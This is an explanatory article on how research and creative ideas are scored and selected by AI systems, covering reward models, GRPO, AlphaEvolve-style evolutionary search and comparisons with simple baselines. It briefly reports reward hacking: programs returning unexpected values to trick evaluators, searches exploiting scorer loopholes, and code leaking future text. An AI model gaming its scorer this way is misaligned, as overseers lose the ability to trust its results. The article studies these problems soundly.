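# Reward signals for scoring and selecting ideas in automated research and creative generation

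## What does it mean to reward an idea?

In machine learning, a reward is a number that a person or program assigns to a model's output, and that a search or training procedure then tries to increase. Rewards suit tasks where success is easy to define, such as games or mathematics problems with a known answer. Researchers now also assign them to ideas, such as proposed experiments, hypotheses, algorithms and story premises, because a large language model can write proposals far faster than any laboratory can test them. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *IDEAREWARD* that the bottleneck has shifted from producing research ideas to evaluating and choosing among them before running experiments.

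Systems that generate and score ideas share a loop. A model called the idea generator proposes several candidates. A scorer, which may be ordinary code, a trained model or a person, gives each candidate a number or ranks them. The system then uses the scores, and often the loop repeats.

Suppose a laboratory has a program that reads 90% of handwritten digits correctly. The laboratory asks a language model for improvements, receives five ideas, and scores them in three ways.

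| Idea | Accuracy when run | Reward model's score | Language-model judge's rating (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on slightly rotated copies of each image | 94% | 1.0 | 6 |
| Average the answers of five separately trained copies | 92% | 0.4 | 5 |
| Train for twice as long | 91% | −0.8 | 3 |
| Remove smudged images from the training data | 90% | −0.2 | 5 |
| Work out the order of the pen strokes and classify that | 88% | 2.0 | 9 |

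The accuracies come from code that runs each version and counts correct answers. The reward model was trained on reviewers' past choices between ideas, and the judge is a chatbot asked for its opinion. The rotated copies rank first when the ideas are run, but both models rank the pen strokes first. It isn't obvious which ranking is right, because the 88% may reflect a clumsy first attempt at a hard idea.

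### Three uses of a score

The simplest use of a score is to filter finished ideas. In best-of-N selection, the system generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Here N is five, and the laboratory keeps the rotated copies if it trusts the measurement, or the pen strokes if it trusts either model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that this does not change the generator's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so the next request goes to the same model. Best-of-N also always returns a candidate, even when all of them are poor.

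A score can instead decide what a search develops next. In evolutionary search, the laboratory would put the two best ideas, rotation and averaging, into a new prompt and ask for variants, which might combine the two or stretch the images as well as rotating them. It would then score the variants, keep the best and repeat. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, runs this kind of loop. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator that does the scoring. Early scores matter more here than in filtering, because an idea that scores poorly at first is not developed further. The pen-stroke idea would be dropped at 88%, even if three rounds of work could have taken it to 96%.

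The remaining use of a reward is to change the generator. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator's weights to make ideas like the high-scoring ones more likely and ideas like the low-scoring ones less likely. These changes persist after the current problem, including the effects of any mistakes in the scores.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tried all three uses with one scorer. Language models proposed changes to a training program, and an automated system wrote the code, ran the experiment and returned the result. One task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems, where the starting program reached 48.0% accuracy. The best of 50 ideas from Claude-4.5-Sonnet reached 60.4%. Evolutionary search with the same model reached 69.4%, though it had tested more ideas. The other task was to speed up the training of a small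 language model. There the researchers compared the two methods using GPT-5, with equal budgets of 80, 160 and 240 ideas, and search did clearly better as soon as it had earlier results to build on. Reinforcement learning raised the average score but not the best one, which is a serious drawback for anyone who needs a single good idea.

### Scorers, from measurement to opinion

A programmed scorer is ordinary code that runs a candidate and measures the result. The amount of computation it needs depends on what it runs. *AutoSOTA* (2026) says that light, deterministic evaluators suffice for a single algorithm, whereas each score in its own task requires a full machine-learning experiment. Si and colleagues allowed 25 minutes of training per idea on the language-model task, so a batch of 80 ideas needs more than 33 hours of running time, which they spread over many machines.

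That money buys the laboratory an execution reward, a score that comes from implementing the idea and measuring how well it performs. The score can still mislead, because evaluation code measures only what its author chose to measure. A search may raise the score without making real progress, which is called reward hacking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) mentions programs that return an unexpected type of value to trick the evaluator. A person or model must also turn an idea written in prose into code, so the score partly reflects the implementation. When GPT-5 implemented Claude-4.5-Sonnet's ideas for the mathematics task, 42% of them ran to a valid result, compared with 84% when Claude implemented the same ideas itself. Many questions have no evaluator at all. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists algorithms, proofs, code and benchmarks as the areas that suit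 this approach.

When running an idea is too slow or impossible, a scorer has to predict how good it is. A reward model is trained on preferences or outcomes to make this kind of prediction. Most of the work is in collecting the training data. Xin and colleagues used 19,670 pairs of ideas, drawn from conference reviews, citation counts and artificial comparisons. Reviews take months and citations take years, but a trained model scores a new idea in seconds. It can miss whatever its training data missed, and it may fail on material unlike that data. Xin and colleagues tested eight reward models built for general chatbot answers on pairs of accepted and rejected conference submissions. The models picked the accepted submission between 48% and 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

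A language-model judge can score ideas without a dataset of verdicts. Someone writes a prompt that describes what makes an idea good, adds one or two candidates, and gets a rating or a preference within seconds or minutes. This scorer is the easiest to set up, but its behaviour is the hardest to characterize. *IdeaScientist* (2026) collects evidence that such judges disagree with one another, favour their own writing and reward style. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that small changes to the prompt greatly affect how accurately a judge assesses novelty, and that letting the judge look up related work or reason for longer offers limited help. Asking several models doesn't solve these problems, because their agreement may only reflect shared habits.

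Of these scorers, only the code is not learned. The reward model and the judge both get their standards from data, but the reward model's developers trained it on this particular task and could check it against known verdicts, while the judge's standards for good research come from its general training. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. The scorer in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes out its reasoning like a judge, but it is a reward model because it was trained on pairs of papers to pick the one with more citations.

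### Training a reward model on pairs

Tong and colleagues chose pairs because comparing two ideas is easier than giving a single idea a mark. Many reward models learn this way. As Lambert describes, an engineer takes a language model and adds a small final layer that outputs one number, r, for each text. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, then turns two such numbers into a probability:

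P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the digit-reading example, the pen strokes score 2.0 and the rotated copies score 1.0. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a reviewer would prefer the pen strokes with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training compares these predictions with what reviewers chose. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reviewer's choice. If the reviewer chose the pen strokes, the penalty is 0.31; if the reviewer chose the rotated copies, it is 1.31. Each training step then adjusts the two scores to reduce the penalty. The adjustment is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the option the reviewer rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.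 Over thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best reproduce the reviewers' choices.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. An idea with a score of 2.0 is predicted to beat one with a score of 1.0, but the scores don't show whether either idea is good. A laboratory that wants to know whether any of its five ideas deserves funding needs some other standard.

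*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the formula and notes that real preferences often violate them. One is transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Another is that the choices do not depend on who makes them. The most doubtful assumption for ideas is that a single number determines every preference. If one reviewer likes the pen strokes for their originality and another likes the rotated copies because they will work, they disagree because they are measuring different things, which the formula averages.

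### From scores to training: GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train a generator on scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. Earlier methods trained another large model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves memory by using the average score of a group of outputs instead.

1. Give the generator the same problem several times and collect a group of outputs. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
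2. Score every output.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result is the output's advantage.
5. Adjust the weights so that outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Limits on each step keep the model from changing too fast.

In one line, advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

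With accuracy as the reward, the five ideas have a mean of 91 and a standard deviation of 2. The rotated copies get (94 − 91) / 2 = +1.5 and averaging gets +0.5. Longer training improved on the original program but gets 0 because it was average for the group. Removing smudged images gets −0.5 and the pen strokes get −1.5. After many such rounds, the generator will propose more adjustments like rotation and fewer like the pen strokes.

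Because the formula divides by the spread, the advantages would be exactly the same if the five ideas had reached 91.3, 91.1, 91.0, 90.9 and 90.7%, even though the differences would be a tenth as large and might be pure chance. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a related problem for right-or-wrong answers, where dividing by the spread inflates the advantages in nearly unanimous groups. One fix is to drop the division, but Lambert points out that a group with one rare success among many failures then counts for less, and such groups may be the most useful for learning. If all the outputs score the same, the formula reduces to 0/0, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, and the group provides no learning signal.

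GRPO can use scores from any source. Tong and colleagues had their trained judge compare every idea in a group with every other, and used each idea's share of wins as its reward. Five ideas would need ten comparisons, and an idea that won three of its four would receive a reward of 0.75.

### Quality, novelty and feasibility

Researchers usually separate at least three ways in which one idea can be better than another. Quality is how good the idea is overall, or how well it works when someone carries it out. Novelty is how far it departs from what already exists, and feasibility is whether people could carry it out with the resources they have. *LDC* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2024) trained separate reward models for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, the last meaning the likelihood that an idea achieves its aim. Conference reviews gave no feasibility or effectiveness scores, so the language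 model Llama 3 generated training scores for both from the papers and reviews.

An idea can score well on novelty and poorly on feasibility, or the reverse. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers to write ideas and to review them blind. The reviewers judged the language model's ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a similar gap across several benchmarks. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, by Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), a panel of language-model judges gave one idea-generating system 7.16 out of 10 for originality and 4.37 for feasibility, and gave another 4.69 and 7.90. Both systems ran on the same underlying model, GPT-5.4, so the way a system prompts and revises can greatly change the balance between originality and feasibility. The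 panel's originality scores matched expert ratings only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.36 to 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Higher scores on one dimension also don't always come with lower scores on the other. When the underlying model was GLM-5.2, Yu and colleagues' own system beat the first of the two systems on both.

Using a single reward means settling such conflicts in advance by choosing how much each criterion counts, and that choice can determine which idea wins. Suppose the laboratory rates the rotated copies 2 for novelty and 9 for feasibility, and the pen strokes 9 and 3. With equal weights, the pen strokes have the higher weighted average, 6.0 to 5.5. If feasibility counts double, the rotated copies win, 6.7 to 5.0.

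## How does evolutionary code search score and select programs?

Criteria are easier to weigh against each other when the user can write the goal as code. Evolutionary code search, which AlphaEvolve uses, works on such problems.

FunSearch, Google DeepMind's 2023 predecessor to AlphaEvolve, evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines. It drew millions of samples from small language models and needed a scorer that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. It needs only thousands of samples, and its scorer can run for hours.

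### One round of AlphaEvolve

1. **The user supplies a seed program and a scorer.** The seed has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. The user marks which parts of the code the system may change. The scorer returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.
2. **The system draws programs from its database.** The database holds earlier programs with their scores. The system picks one as the parent to modify and several others as inspiration.
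3. **The system builds a prompt.** The prompt contains these programs, their scores, instructions and any background the user has added. In an example about classifying images, the prompt shows an earlier program with an average score of 0.513 and the parent with 0.624, and asks for a new idea to improve the code.
4. **A language model writes a change.** It lists the exact lines to replace and the new lines to put there. In the example, it doubles the number of processing blocks in the classifier and switches to a different training algorithm. The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash for a high volume of proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
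5. **The scorer runs the new program.** The user can set up tests of increasing difficulty, so that weak programs fail early and cheaply. This matters when a full evaluation takes 100 hours of computing.
6. **Good programs go back into the database**, where later rounds can use them as parents or inspiration.

The score affects which programs survive. It also appears in the prompt, where the model can compare stronger programs with weaker ones. The model's weights do not change during the search.

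AlphaEvolve's main score comes from a programmed evaluator rather than a learned one, so if the language model makes a confident but wrong suggestion, the resulting program runs badly and gets a low score. This means AlphaEvolve can't work on problems that need manual experiments, though a simulation can sometimes replace the real system. To find a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, the researchers scored candidates in a simulator built on past workloads, then tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used. Google adopted the rule, which recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources across all its data centres.

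Writing a first scorer can be quick. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, reports an average preparation time of up to a few hours. Finding one that leads to useful answers can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

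A correct scorer may still give too little information to guide the search. In the kissing problem, the aim is to arrange as many equal spheres as possible around a central one, all touching it and none overlapping. A scorer that only accepts or rejects arrangements gives the same result for one slight overlap as for many large ones. Mathematicians instead penalized each overlapping pair. For spheres of radius 1 whose centres are a distance d apart, the penalty is 2 − d whenever d is below 2. A pair 1.5 apart gets a penalty of 0.5 and a pair 1.99 apart gets 0.01, so the score improves as overlaps shrink. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number of spheres from 592 to 593.

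### Islands and MAP-Elites

A search that always builds on its highest-scoring programs soon fills its database with near copies of one idea, and ideas that score poorly at first, such as the pen strokes in the digit-reading example, disappear. To counteract this, AlphaEvolve's database borrows from two older techniques, islands and MAP-Elites. Novikov and colleagues don't publish the details of how it combines them.

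Islands are separate populations of programs. The system picks each island's parents from that island's own population and occasionally copies good programs between islands. A program that scores well early on one island can't immediately displace programs on the others, so several lineages have time to improve.

MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by their properties and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such properties. Suppose the laboratory sorts its digit-reading programs by length and number of branches, the points where a program chooses between actions.

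| | Under 100 lines | 100–299 lines | 300 lines or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few branches** | Rotated copies, 94% | Average of five copies, 92% | Empty |
| **Many branches** | Empty | Smudged images removed, 90% | Pen strokes, 88% |

The program that trains for twice as long is missing, even though it scored 91%. It is short and has few branches, so it was placed in the same cell as the rotated-copies program and scored lower. The pen-strokes program remains despite its lower score because no other program shares its cell.

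Now three new programs arrive:

- A short program with few branches both rotates and stretches the images, and reaches 93%. The grid rejects it, because its cell already holds a program at 94%. It would have won any other cell.
- A revised pen-stroke program, still long and full of branches, reaches 91% and replaces the version at 88%. Two more rounds of work might take it to 96%, ahead of everything else.
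- A long program with few branches reaches only 80%. It gets a place anyway, because its cell was empty.

The grid directs some of the search to weak programs because one of them may lead to a better one. Whether this helps depends on which properties define the cells. Length and branching are easy to measure, but two quite different ideas can have the same length, and the same idea can occupy two cells if one version contains unnecessary code.

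Using several scores can also preserve variety. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing for more than one measure often improved results on the one they cared about. They suggest that programs that score well on different measures tend to have different structures, so showing them to the model together leads to more varied proposals.

### Search mode

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "search mode" in which a language model writes programs that search for good mathematical objects. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and the program's score is that object's score. Asking the model for a program costs far more than checking one object, so if each request produced only one candidate object, a conventional search could test vastly more candidates for the same money. In search mode, one request can lead to millions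 of checks.

Each new program also starts from the best object found so far. Programs that explore broadly tend to do well early in a run, and later ones specialize in small refinements. The final object may therefore result from a chain of programs. This makes individual scores harder to interpret, since a program that starts near the record can score well while contributing almost nothing.

Search mode produces objects that people can inspect, but the programs that found them are often hard to understand. When the mathematicians wanted a general rule, they used generalizer mode, which scores a program on how well it handles many sizes of the same problem.

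### One problem from scorer to record

The mathematicians used search mode on a question about curves that is related to Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Take a curve f that never goes below zero and is confined to an interval of length one half. Slide a mirror image of the curve across the original, and at each position measure the area under the product of the two. These areas form a new curve, the autoconvolution of f. The quantity to minimize is

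ratio = (highest point of the autoconvolution) / (area under f)²

Mathematicians had already proved that no curve can have a ratio below 1.28. The lowest possible ratio is unknown, but it can be no higher than the ratio of any curve found so far.

A computer can calculate the ratio exactly for a step function, a curve made of flat pieces. With n pieces of equal width and heights a₁ to aₙ, the ratio is

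2n × (the largest value, over all k, of the sum of aᵢaⱼ with i + j = k) / (a₁ + … + aₙ)²

A single flat piece gives a ratio of 2. For two pieces with heights 2 and 1, the three sums are 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and 1 × 1 = 1. The largest is 4, so the ratio is 4 × 4 / 3² = 1.78. Adding a third piece of height 0.75 lowers the ratio to 1.71. The scorer needs only a few lines of code, and it can return the ratio with a minus sign because AlphaEvolve maximizes its scores.

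| Curve | Ratio (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One flat piece | 2 |
| Two pieces, heights 2 and 1 | 1.78 |
| A simple formula once conjectured to be the best possible | 1.5708 |
| Best known before AlphaEvolve | 1.50992 |
| AlphaEvolve's first result, with 600 pieces | 1.5053 |
| AlphaEvolve's later result | 1.5032 |

The researchers beat the old record for a few dollars in language-model fees by running a cheap model many times. The cheap model needed about twice as many requests as a more capable one, but the capable model cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) On a harder problem, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. Another mathematician, Damek Davis, later tried a range of optimization methods on the curve problem and couldn't improve on AlphaEvolve's result.

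AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032 with help from mathematicians, who told it about a known method for choosing which way to adjust a curve. The evolved programs then found an effective way to use the method. Such advice can determine whether a search succeeds. On a problem about sets of whole numbers and their differences, AlphaEvolve failed to beat the best known value of 2.6571 (lower is better) until the researchers showed it code for a classical construction. It then reached 2.6390.

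### Adding a language model's opinion

Some desirable properties are hard to measure with code. Novikov and colleagues give simplicity as an example. A scorer can count lines, but a short program may still be difficult to follow. AlphaEvolve can therefore ask a language model to grade a program on such a property. The user can add the grade to the other scores or use it to filter out programs.

Grading programs for simplicity with a language model adds a learned standard to a search that otherwise depends on measurement. The risks differ depending on whether the grade is an additional score or a filter. Suppose one digit-reading program reaches 94% with tangled code and another reaches 93% with tidy code. An additional score may help the tidy program survive alongside the tangled one. With a filter, one mistaken grade could remove the better program and every improvement that might have come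 from it. In both cases, the search starts to favour programs that the model grades as simple. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that its searches exploited loopholes, including unreliable answers from cheap language models.

Novikov and colleagues credit programmed scoring with letting AlphaEvolve continue for many rounds without building on the language model's false claims. They did not optimize the system for scoring by language models. They contrast it with Google's AI Co-Scientist, which uses prose for both the hypotheses it evolves and the criteria it evaluates them by.

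### How much does the evolution contribute?

AlphaEvolve's record-setting results show that the whole system works, but a capable model with a good scorer might have found many of them without evolution, by sampling programs independently and keeping the best one (best-of-N selection).

Novikov and colleagues ran a related test of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and the kissing problem. In one version of the system, they gave the model the original seed program every time, so it could not build on earlier successes. Averaged over three runs, this version did significantly worse than the full system. This is direct evidence that evolution improves the search, but it covers only two problems and comes from the system's own developers.

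Outside researchers have mostly worked with similar open-source systems, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, because AlphaEvolve's code is closed. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, according to Tamulevičius, a Google engineer. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which uses islands, outperformed both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. Such comparisons can show which evolutionary system is better, but they don't test whether a problem needs evolution.

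*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods, independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. The second method generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, and asks for another batch. It uses scores only to pick the best program at the end.

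All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and had $20 to spend on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. Five of the nine show how mixed the results were:

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling | AlphaEvolve (as published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
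| The curve problem above (lower is better) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| A second curve problem (higher is better) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Heilbronn: place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible (higher is better) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing problem in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
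| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

These results count against ShinkaEvolve's complexity more than against evolution in general. Sequential conditioned sampling also builds on earlier programs, and it did better than independent sampling on most of the problems in the table. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so some of the close results may be due to chance. AlphaEvolve remained far ahead on the kissing problem, but it probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge, and the comparison can't separate those advantages from its search method.

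Changing the problem had a clearer effect. On an inequality from Fourier analysis, all three methods lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the scorer so that the search covered a wider class of functions and was easier to optimize. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. The prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. When one system in a comparison gets better hints, readers can easily credit its search method for the improvement.

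The same researchers found a different problem when the score was noisy. They used two evolutionary systems (ShinkaEvolve and one other) and independent sampling to design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions through several calls to a language model. All three methods chose procedures whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on new questions. The simpler method of asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about five points. With a small set of questions, the top-scoring procedure is often just lucky, and a longer search provides more chances to find a lucky one. Retesting the leading candidates on more questions led independent sampling to a procedure whose accuracy held up on new questions.

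### Counting runs and tokens

Luck also affects comparisons between evolutionary systems. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three open systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. Each system made 40 independent runs of 200 proposals per task, all with the same language model. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data to many locations cheaply, EvoX ranked last on the expected result of a single run but first on the best result from 40 runs.

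| System on Cloudcast | Expected score from one run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

The best way to divide a budget also varied. On a task about serving language models, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. Many papers report a single run of fixed length, which can rank the systems incorrectly.

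In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the same team (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evolutionary prompt contains the current program and a selection of earlier ones, while a request for an independent program contains only the task. Each evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent program. At typical prices, the money spent on 200 OpenEvolve proposals would buy about 900 independent programs. Comparing 200 proposals with 200 independent programs therefore gives evolution a much larger budget. The comparison by Si and colleagues, in which evolutionary search beat best-of-N selection, also matched the number of ideas rather than tokens.

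With equal tokens, and without the programs that had exploited flaws in the scorers, evolution's advantage over independent sampling was 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. Independent sampling was slightly ahead in one of those 12. The other three combinations were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution won by 23% to 28%. Counting tokens instead of proposals mattered less than the paper's title suggests. Evolution's advantage was already 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations with equal proposals, and switching to tokens reduced the average advantage only from 9% to 7%.

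On circle packing, two of the three systems beat independent sampling by 4% at equal cost. AlphaEvolve's published record on that problem improved on the previous one by less than 0.1%, so 4% is a very large gain for someone trying to set a record. It may not justify a more complicated system for someone who needs only a decent packing.

The comparison also stopped at a point that favoured sampling. The researchers had a limited pool of independent programs, so they could use only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' data. At that point, doubling the number of independent programs did not improve the circle packing result and improved the Heilbronn result by 1.4%, while the evolutionary runs were still improving. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a case where a longer run helped. On the second curve problem, AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment. After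 other researchers achieved 0.9016 with a different method, the mathematicians ran AlphaEvolve for several more hours and reached 0.961. The longer run also used step functions with 50,000 pieces instead of 50, so part of the gain came from the larger search space.

Evolution's advantage also depends on the language model. Oved and colleagues ran their main comparison with GPT-5 mini. When they repeated the three computer-systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage with the same number of tokens was 30%. On Cloudcast, the advantage rose from almost nothing to between 53% and 59%.

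## What happens when a model is trained on the results of its own ideas?

AlphaEvolve and its open-source counterparts search for ideas without changing the language model. Si and colleagues tried both this kind of search and training the model on the scores of its own ideas. Earlier human studies by members of the team had found that language models' ideas often look convincing but don't work well when researchers carry them out, so the team based each idea's reward on the results of executing it.

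### From a written idea to a score

The automated system that runs the ideas has three parts. The implementer turns each idea into code by giving a language model the idea and the original program and asking for 10 versions of the edit. If an edit can't be applied to the program, the model receives the error log and tries again, up to twice. The implementer keeps the first edit that can be applied, whether or not the resulting program works. The scheduler then finds free GPUs, and a worker runs the experiment and uploads the measurements.

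In the mathematics task, the original program uses GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems. An idea's score is the highest accuracy its program reaches on a separate set of problems within a fixed training time.

The other task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The clock stops when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to 3.28. Timing every idea to that point would make some experiments far longer than others, so the researchers gave each idea 25 minutes and scored it by 1 / loss. They timed only the best idea on the original task. They also locked the evaluation code, because some early programs had leaked future text to the model.

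### Searching with a fixed model

In the first round of the search, a language model proposes a batch of new ideas, 50 for mathematics or 80 for nanoGPT. Later batches also include variants, for which the model is given earlier ideas that beat the original program and tries to combine their strengths. For the rest of the batch, it is given a random selection of earlier ideas and told to propose something completely different. Variants make up half of the second batch and a growing share of later ones.

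| Task | Original program | Best idea from the search | Best human solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy (higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| nanoGPT training time (lower is better) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The two human results set very different standards. The 68.8% was the best result in a Stanford graduate class that was assigned the same problem. The 2.1 minutes was the top time on a public leaderboard in December 2025, and the search's best time was much slower. The search chose its best mathematics idea by accuracy on the same problems that the table reports, so some of the 69.4% may be luck.

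Claude-4.5-Sonnet reached 69.4% in only the second round after the initial batch. It found that a simpler training formula than GRPO worked better in this setting, and then tuned the program's numerical settings. It made no further progress, and GPT-5 also levelled off early. Only Claude-4.5-Opus kept improving. Its best nanoGPT idea came in the ninth round and combined several changes to the network's design with new settings. Si and colleagues did not test whether any of the winning ideas would help larger models.

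### Training the idea generator

For the training experiment, Si and colleagues applied GRPO to the open model Qwen3-30B. The model received the same prompt every time, containing the original program and a request for improvements. In each round, the researchers ran and scored either 256 mathematics ideas on one processor each or 128 nanoGPT ideas on eight each, which took 1,024 processors. An idea whose code failed got a score of 0.

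| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average mathematics score (40 rounds) | 0.253 | 0.343 |
| Average nanoGPT score (68 rounds) | 0.194 | 0.246 |
| nanoGPT ideas that were one of two common changes | 51 of 128 | 119 of 128 |

The average score rose on both tasks, but the best score in each round went up and down without a clear trend. After training, the average mathematics score was still below the original program's 0.480, partly because some scores were zero. The diversity of the nanoGPT ideas collapsed. Two changes were common among them, swapping the method that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range and averaging the network's weights from different points in training. Both are easy to implement.

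The model writes out its reasoning before it states an idea. This reasoning quickly became shorter during training, whereas it usually gets longer when models are trained on mathematics problems. In the first 20 rounds, ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run than those that followed short reasoning. Si and colleagues suspect that training discourages long reasoning because it leads to more complicated ideas, which are harder to implement.

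### Why rewarding the average favours safe ideas

On nanoGPT, an ambitious idea could raise the score only slightly. The original program has a loss of 3.255 in the 25-minute test, for a score of 0.307. The best idea from the whole evolutionary search had a loss of 3.141, for a score of 0.318. Compared with the original program, matching that record would raise the score by 0.011, while a crash would lower it by 0.307. An idea that matches the record when it runs would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to score higher, on average, than a trivial change that always runs and improves nothing.

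The average score could have risen only because more of the ideas ran. If every working idea scored the same as the original program, increasing the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would raise the average from 0.194 to 0.246.

The ideas from the evolutionary search show a similar conflict between average and best results. When GPT-5 proposed changes to numerical settings for nanoGPT, the average loss was 3.254 and the best was 3.195. When it proposed new methods, the average was much worse, at 3.894, but the best was 3.170. GPT-5 proposed over five times as many new methods as settings changes, so the new methods had more chances to produce the best result. Still, a generator trained on these averages would learn to propose settings changes.

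Repetition makes the problem worse. GRPO scores each output separately, so the fiftieth copy of an idea gets the same reward as the first. An above-average idea that appears 50 times in a batch shifts the model's weights toward it 50 times, while a brilliant idea that appears once does so only once. The common idea then appears more often in the next batch. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes recent research that attributes the loss of variety to this feedback loop, which comes from maximizing the average reward itself.

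Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the mathematics task. Adding ideas and results from the previous round to the prompt brought no significant improvement. A bonus for longer outputs kept the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward no longer rose. A penalty for sharing words with the previous round's ideas kept the ideas from growing more alike, but scores improved about as much as without it. The team stopped these runs early, so they can't rule out a benefit that takes longer to appear.

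### Rewarding the best result instead

A laboratory looking for a discovery needs one excellent solution, and it doesn't matter how bad the other attempts are. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, built a training method around this point. Their system, TTT-Discover, trains a model on a single problem and keeps the best solution it finds. It replaces the average reward with an entropic objective:

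J = log E[exp(βR)]

R is the score of an output, and E is the average over everything the model might produce. The number β controls how much extra weight high scores receive. In the full method, the system calculates J for each starting solution and averages the results.

Suppose a model could follow one of two policies, or ways of choosing outputs. Policy A always scores 0.6. Policy B scores 1.0 one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise.

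| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| J with β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | A |
| J with β = 10 | 6.00 | 7.76 | B |

With β = 10, policy B's average is 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e⁵ = 2,202.6 + 133.6 = 2,336.2, and its logarithm is 7.76. Nearly all of the average comes from the one output in ten that scores 1.0. The preference switches from A to B at about β = 3, and as β grows further, only the maximum score matters.

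No single β suits a whole run. Early on, a few attempts may be far better than the rest, and with a large β they could dominate training and make it unstable. Later improvements are tiny and would get almost no extra weight if β were small. TTT-Discover therefore recalculates β for each group of attempts. It gives each attempt a share of the weight proportional to exp(βR), and raises β until the KL divergence between these shares and equal shares, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, reaches ln 2. Dividing all the weight equally among half of the attempts and ignoring the rest would give the same divergence.

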